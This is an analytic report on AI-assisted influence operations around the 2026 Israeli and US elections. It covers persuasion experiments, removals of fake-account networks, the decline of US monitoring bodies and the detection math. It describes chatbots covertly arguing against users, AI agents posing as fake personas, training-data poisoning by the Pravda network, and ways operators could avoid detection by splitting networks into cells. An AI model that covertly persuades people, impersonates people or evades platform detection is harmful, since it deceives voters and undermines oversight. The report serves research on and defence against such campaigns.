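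The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive chatbots supplied the most information, both true and false. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, an author of both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

These findings matter for open-weight models because anyone who holds the weights can train a model to persuade, much as they can train it to stop refusing requests. They would need examples of successful persuasion. Britain's AI Security Institute does not let researchers share most transcripts from a later experiment, partly because someone could use them for such training.

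In that experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about British policies. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 8.2 more than randomly chosen members of the public.

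Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among people the researchers contacted again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From a paid conversation to a passing comment

Participants in these experiments agree to discuss a set topic, are usually paid, and read several replies to their own arguments. In the 2026 study, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone scrolling through Facebook hasn't signed up for a discussion and may look at a stranger's comment for two seconds or not see it at all.

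A fake account also has to give up much of what makes AI persuasive. In the 2026 study, the models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An agent posing as a graphic designer in Atlanta can't answer every comment with 300 words of statistics in under a second without looking like a machine. It could still match a good human persuader if someone were willing to have a long exchange with it.

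In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much covert persuasion by a chatbot changes people's political views. They gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots argued against their users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

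The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden arguments would have shifted about 1% of votes, a result that could easily have been chance, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% of the people meant to receive hidden arguments never saw one. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.60). That is still a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so brief asides seem to persuade less even when people see them.

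That experiment used a chatbot rather than fake accounts. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised a racial justice organisation's posts to about a million Facebook users and varied the comments underneath, using ones that real people had written. Posts with opposing comments got about 43% more reactions, comments and shares than posts without comments, while supportive comments made little difference.

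However, only about 0.25% of users expanded a post that had no comments, and about 0.3% expanded one that did. At the higher rate, a comment under a post that a million people scroll past would have about 3,000 potential readers. If it changed the minds of one in fifty, it would persuade 60 people. Comments on ordinary posts may get more readers than those on advertisements, since 86% of the Americans Donati and Song surveyed said they read comments at least sometimes.

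Comments can affect those who do read them. In a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song showed people the same kinds of posts and comments. Opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%. This is probably the best available evidence that IntelEye's method could work, although an AI-written comment might be more or less convincing than a real one. The Facebook experiment also could not test whether comments earn a post extra reach, which the "Mother-Child" network was seeking, because the researchers set their advertisements to reach as many people as possible regardless of engagement.

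Small rewards from bots seem to have less influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) had accounts that appeared to be bots or humans give Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards did not make users more active, and those that bots said they had given at random could reduce activity. Oda and colleagues caution that users may be less resistant to bots that hold conversations.

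### The Russian accounts of 2016

The best-known real campaign also seems to have changed few minds. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. The study detected no effect on opinions or turnout, and found that 1% of users saw 70% of the material.

The study covered only Twitter and may have missed a small effect. The agency may also have cared more about spreading distrust than about changing votes. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of the weak result to the limits of human staff, who cost money and can test only a limited number of messages.

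AI removes some of those limits, but it does not by itself put posts in front of more people. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argued in 2026 that the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness. A cheap agent can write for 1,000 accounts, but if only the same few enthusiasts follow them, the campaign would have the same problem as the agency's, though it would cost less.

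### Harms that do not need persuasion

A campaign can mislead people about what others think without changing their own views. If forty fake accounts praise a plan to close a local library, a reader who wants to keep the library open may conclude that most of the town disagrees and skip the council meeting. The University of British Columbia's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), a statement on the *Science* version of the swarms paper, calls this "synthetic consensus: the illusion that everyone agrees".

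There is little direct evidence on this harm. The USC agents could make a hashtag look popular, but only to other agents. Most persuasion experiments measure only participants' own opinions, so they would miss the library supporter who stayed at home. Researchers could measure the effect by also asking participants what they think their neighbours believe.

Harassment does not depend on persuasion either. The Chinese police user's drafts claimed that harassment had silenced some dissidents. Agents could make such attacks easier by writing thousands of different insults and answering the target's replies at any hour. Schroeder and colleagues warn that the victim might withdraw from public life before anyone establishes that the attackers are not real.

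Fake accounts also make people suspicious of real ones. Readers may dismiss a genuine opponent as a bot, and politicians can use the accusation to avoid answering critics. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure for this reason. News reports about undetectable agents could create the same suspicion, particularly if the reports are exaggerated.

Some propaganda may be published to influence language models rather than human readers. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The articles are probably meant to be collected as training data for language models, which could later repeat the claims to users who have never seen the sites.

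### Applying the results to the 2026 campaigns

The simulations make it more plausible that agents wrote, shared and adjusted posts without a person approving each one. They are not evidence that agents opened the accounts, because the researchers supplied the simulated accounts. They also can't show whether agents would keep coordinating while a platform was removing them.

The persuasion results are even harder to apply. The Iranian network relied heavily on memes, while the studies of AI persuasion used conversations. Its nearly 80,000 followers are also not enough to estimate its influence, which would require figures such as how many American voters saw each post and how often they replied. The chatbot experiments also did not test a false identity. A voter might trust a supposed neighbour more than a chatbot, or might ignore a stranger whose arguments they would have considered in a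 paid study.

IntelEye may have data that would answer some of these questions, such as which accounts survived on live platforms and how real users responded. Its co-founder has said only that IntelEye's comments had little success.

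## What platforms and governments did, and what two elections showed

Social media companies can see things that IntelEye has not shared, such as which fake accounts survived on their services and who replied to them. They also knew about some of the activity before the public did. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* reports that, according to a US security official who spoke to the Times, social media companies and US intelligence learned of IntelEye's campaign earlier in the year. Major technology companies then helped identify who was behind the four campaigns. Much of the platforms' response therefore came before 18 September.

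### Removals before and after the article

TikTok and Meta had reported in 2026 that people were using AI to create accounts and content on their platforms. In late August, Meta announced that it had removed the Iranian network aimed at Americans and the Israeli "Mother-Child" network.

At about the same time, X announced that it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, called this X's first public takedown in years. About 200 of the accounts posted about American AI and energy policy, with complaints about electricity prices, strain on the grid and data-centre companies profiting at consumers' expense. In June OpenAI had described Chinese users who requested comments on the same subject, so the two companies may have seen parts of the same operation.

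The bot farm could also be the Chinese campaign in the Times article, since the platform and timing fit. But 200,000 accounts is a lot for what officials described as an experiment, and X's announcement, as DiResta relays it, does not mention agents. Most of the accounts may have been idle, like the ones Meta found in Pakistan, in which case the total would be a poor measure of the operators' activity.

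On 8 October OpenAI announced that it had disrupted the Iranian "Bogus Bylines" operation and a Russian one it called "Dark Clark". On 27 October, the morning of the Israeli election, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that TikTok, Meta and Google were tightening enforcement (Trabelsi, 2026, *הסרת חשבונות וצוותים ייעודיים*, "Account removals and dedicated teams"). The companies were worried about deepfakes, impostor accounts and foreign interference, and were working with Israel's Central Elections Committee. Platforms often make such preparations before a vote, so the Times article was not necessarily the reason.

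### How investigators find a network

Meta said it had found the networks described in its August report through "behavioral signals, technical indicators, and network analysis". An invented example shows how these work together. AI agents on one rented server run forty accounts that campaign against a new tram line. Each account has its own writing style, and nobody reading the comments would guess that the accounts were connected.

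1. A resident reports one account. The platform's records show that it always connects from a data centre, which is unusual for a private person, and that 11 other accounts have used the same address.
2. Nine of these 12 accounts opened on the same afternoon. All 12 comment on tram stories within minutes of publication, even at four in the morning.
3. Several of them help to run a Facebook Page called "Neighbours Against the Tram". Its other administrators lead the investigator to the remaining accounts.

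None of these steps depends on what the comments say, so better writing would not have protected the network. Meta found the same in its work on fraud, where dormant accounts produce no text to judge and some fake charity Pages asked for donations without posting any link that a scanner would flag. Meta detected these schemes through signs of coordination, oddities in how accounts were set up, and tips from partners.

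Large networks are harder to hide because they contain more pairs of accounts that could be linked. A network of n accounts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and any pair might share an address, a device or a habit. The 35 accounts in the Iranian network made 595 pairs, while IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts made 499,500. An AI model can easily give a thousand accounts different voices, but the operator still needs separate phones to keep them from sharing devices. Splitting the network into cells, as the Iranians who targeted Azerbaijan did, can limit how many accounts one link exposes.

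Genuine users share traits too. Students in one hall of residence may use the same internet address, open accounts in the same week and complain about the same rent rise. On a large platform, even rare coincidences produce many false alarms. Investigators therefore look for clusters of accounts and several kinds of evidence before they remove anything.

### Whether detection still works

Meta concluded in August, as it had in 2025, that behavioural detection "remain[s] effective" against influence operations that use AI. It also said it had not seen hostile operators use agents "extensively at scale". That is consistent with what the officials said, because four crude campaigns would hardly count as extensive use. Investigators caught all four, which lends some support to Meta's view of detection.

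Meta's report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it cannot show how many Meta missed. A company could estimate this by hiring outsiders to run harmless fake accounts and counting how many survived. Most of IntelEye's accounts did not work, and if the platforms' defences were the reason, its project may have been an accidental version of this test.

*Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) described a fake Facebook account named "Rebecca Elia", supposedly a 34-year-old football fan from Tel Aviv who hated the government. The account belonged to a foreign influence network. It had 45 mutual friends with Feuer, including journalists and academics, and its posts received hundreds of likes and shares. The case shows that a persona can build a real audience before its network is found, but it does not refute Meta's claim, which is about finding networks eventually.

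Removal also rarely ends an operation. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has followed since 2022, stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It returned in March with the same methods, targeting Hungary before its election. Meta removed the Hungarian effort before the vote, and in late May the campaign went back to its usual targets, France and Germany. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it set up several smaller campaigns with different tactics.

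It is unclear why Doppelganger paused for more than a month. If its staff needed that time to change their methods, agents could be a significant advantage, because they might try a new approach within hours of losing their accounts. Meta expects the next phase of the contest to depend less on content quality than on scale and speed of adaptation, and it called the defenders' advantage "real, but likely not indefinite". The same prospect alarmed the officials, so they and Meta may disagree mainly about how soon it will arrive.

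Defenders can use AI too. In Meta's work against terrorist groups, software that interprets images helped investigators find banned material about ten times faster. Axios reported that Meta was also investing in AI to spot the behaviour of fake accounts and remove them sooner.

### The US bodies that tracked foreign influence

The officials who spoke to the Times worked for a government that had closed or shrunk most of the offices responsible for this problem.

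| Body | Its work | What happened to it | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert influence and shared warnings with platforms | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources and prevent "weaponization" |
| Election staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped state and local officials protect elections | CISA put some on leave in February 2025 and cut support for states | A review of work on misinformation, after President Trump's order against federal censorship |
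| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Tracked and countered foreign propaganda | Its mandate lapsed in December 2024, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed its successor in April 2025 | Rubio said it had censored Americans |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Coordinated intelligence on foreign influence, including in elections | Director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would wind it down | It duplicated other work, and the previous administration had used it to justify censorship |

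Government tips to platforms could lead to censorship. A US agency cannot normally order a company to delete a lawful post, but a tip from the agency might have much the same effect if the company wants to stay on good terms with the government. A warning about foreign accounts could also lead a platform to remove Americans' posts or accounts if they express the same opinions.

In 2026 Sarah Rogers, the under secretary of state for public diplomacy, released documents that she said proved the Global Engagement Center was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that DiResta had helped run. According to DiResta, the center sent the project 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform. None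 of the tips included a request to remove anyone, and the platforms ignored some of what the project sent them.

DiResta is defending her own work, but Representative Jim Jordan had released the full documents three years earlier. Fifteen tips would be very few for a censorship programme, but they are not evidence about the FBI or CISA, which had their own contacts with the companies.

Rogers welcomed X's August announcement as a shift towards exposing propaganda. DiResta answered that Twitter and outside researchers had done the same for years. On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks that had targeted that year's midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran. Teams at Stanford and the Atlantic Council published their analysis on 1 November, a week before the vote. The networks had produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes.

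### Washington before the midterms

In a televised address in July 2026, President Trump warned that election infrastructure was vulnerable to foreign attack and said that China had tried to influence the 2020 election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?*. The same article says that his administration had scaled back its efforts against foreign disinformation. A government can consistently worry about voting machines and leave social media alone, but securing the machines does not address attempts to influence voters' opinions.

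In October, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited sources who described weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners. Some contact remained, since Meta had shared its findings about the Iranian network with US law enforcement that summer. But a company's report to investigators may not reach the state officials who run elections, and local officials need to know whom to call when they see a suspicious rumour about polling stations.

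It is unknown whether any agency, the White House or a congressional committee took action because of the Times article. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, commented on the wider problem four weeks later in a Bloomberg story, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026). He said AI tools could help foreign actors plan operations, choose audiences and make interference more effective. A chatbot can do all three by giving advice, without controlling any accounts.

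### Israel's election

Israel held its election first, on 27 October. That summer its state comptroller, who audits the government, had called the country's preparations against foreign influence "fundamentally deficient". According to Feuer, the comptroller found that the government and prime minister had neglected the problem for years and ignored professional warnings. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel struggles to counter AI-powered foreign disinformation campaigns* adds that there was no national policy and no authority responsible for countering the threat.

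The same Jerusalem Post article says nearly one in five identified campaigns got material into the Israeli media as genuine news. This suggests foreign operators can reach people who never see their accounts. The share among all campaigns may be lower, because those that make the news are more likely to attract investigators.

On 23 August, nearly four weeks before the Times article, the head of police investigations, Boaz Balat, wrote to Israeli technology companies to warn them about their own conduct. His warning covered bots, fake accounts and false information that create an artificial appearance of support. According to Turgeman and Wolman (2026), in *בוטים, פייק והשפעה על הבחירות* ("Bots, fakes and influence on the election"), he said companies that ignored a real suspicion could be legally liable.

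IntelEye's campaign ran that summer and looks like an obvious case for the police to examine, but no inquiry into the company appears to have become public. The police may have been investigating quietly, or may have accepted that the project was research. It is also unclear whether they sent IntelEye the letter.

Most action against other accounts came in the last days before the vote. On 22 October Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, announced the removal of accounts whose activity could allow foreign influence on the election, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Shin Bet deletes online accounts linked to election interference*. A few days later the police had accounts on X removed, the newspaper reported in *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election*.

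By the eve of the vote, the police had taken down two networks behind domestic campaigns. *Israel Police race to stop election disinformation as voting nears* (Turgeman, 2026) reports that they admitted they could identify only a fraction of those responsible. According to the Hebrew version of the story, the police unit told the public to doubt everything that circulates online. This advice might protect voters from some fakes, but it could also make them distrust real news, which the comptroller's report suggests would suit a hostile state as much as having them believe the fakes.

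The public summaries of these removals neither identify AI agents nor rule them out, because Shin Bet and the police were announcing who or what the accounts threatened, not which software ran them.

### The US midterms

Researchers watching the American campaign mostly saw familiar methods. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reported on 23 October that Kremlin-backed groups were reusing tactics from earlier elections to spread distrust. Drozdiak's sources also called Russia the most aggressive country online, with China and Iran active too. The sources feared that hostile states would aim AI-planned campaigns at the midterms, but it was not clear that any were doing so. They named ChatGPT and Claude, both hosted American models, as the tools.

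The best-known case was a fake video that appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, who used to run the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

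Brandt argues that a chatbot can make a lie more credible than any social media post. The operators did not need hundreds of agents for this, because the chatbots repeated the claims to people who had asked about the candidate. Google and Microsoft would have had to stop their own tools from relying on the video to prevent those answers, since better detection of fake accounts would not have done so.

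Cyabra, the Israeli company that had earlier studied Iran's wartime videos, estimated that 18.7% of posts on X about five races on Election Day came from inauthentic accounts, according to Zimmermann (2026), in *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds*. This is the largest figure to come out of the election. Cyabra sells tools that detect such accounts, so it benefits when the problem looks large.

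Even an honest estimate of this kind depends heavily on the detector's mistakes. Let t be the true share of inauthentic posts, s the share of them that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine posts that it wrongly flags. The share it flags is then:

flagged share = s × t + f × (1 − t)

Suppose 18.7% is the raw flagged share, and the detector catches 90% of inauthentic posts and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. The true share would be (0.187 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or about 11%. If the detector instead wrongly flagged 18.7% of genuine posts, the true share could be zero. Cyabra may have corrected for such errors, but readers need its error rates to know how much to trust the figure.

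The estimate is also a share of posts, so it doesn't measure how many people read them. A fifth of the posts could receive a tiny share of the views, as the 2022 tweets with no likes suggest. "Inauthentic" posts can come from a teenager's script, a hired troll or an AI agent, so the figure is not evidence that agents were involved.

### Why agents could have gone unseen

These findings include no campaign in which agents handled every stage. If investigators were unlikely to find and report such a campaign, its absence is only weak evidence against the officials' fears.

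Suppose that before the midterms there was an even chance that someone would run one. If investigators would have exposed it by now nine times out of ten, their silence cuts the chance to about 9%. If they would have exposed it only three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 41%:

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41

The lower detection rate seems closer to the truth. Platforms often cannot tell what controls an account, and a privately run model leaves no prompts for an AI company to find. The Israeli police said they were missing most of the people responsible. In the United States, fewer federal staff were available to publish a warning, and outside researchers no longer received the kind of data Twitter had released in 2022.

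A very large or successful campaign would have been harder to miss, because users would have noticed the accounts, journalists would have asked about them, and the platforms would have had a strong reason to act. The lack of such a case is therefore stronger evidence against a huge agent-run campaign than against several small ones like Iran's 35 accounts.

Meta will probably not describe the networks it removed around the two elections until early 2027, judging by the timing of its last two reports.
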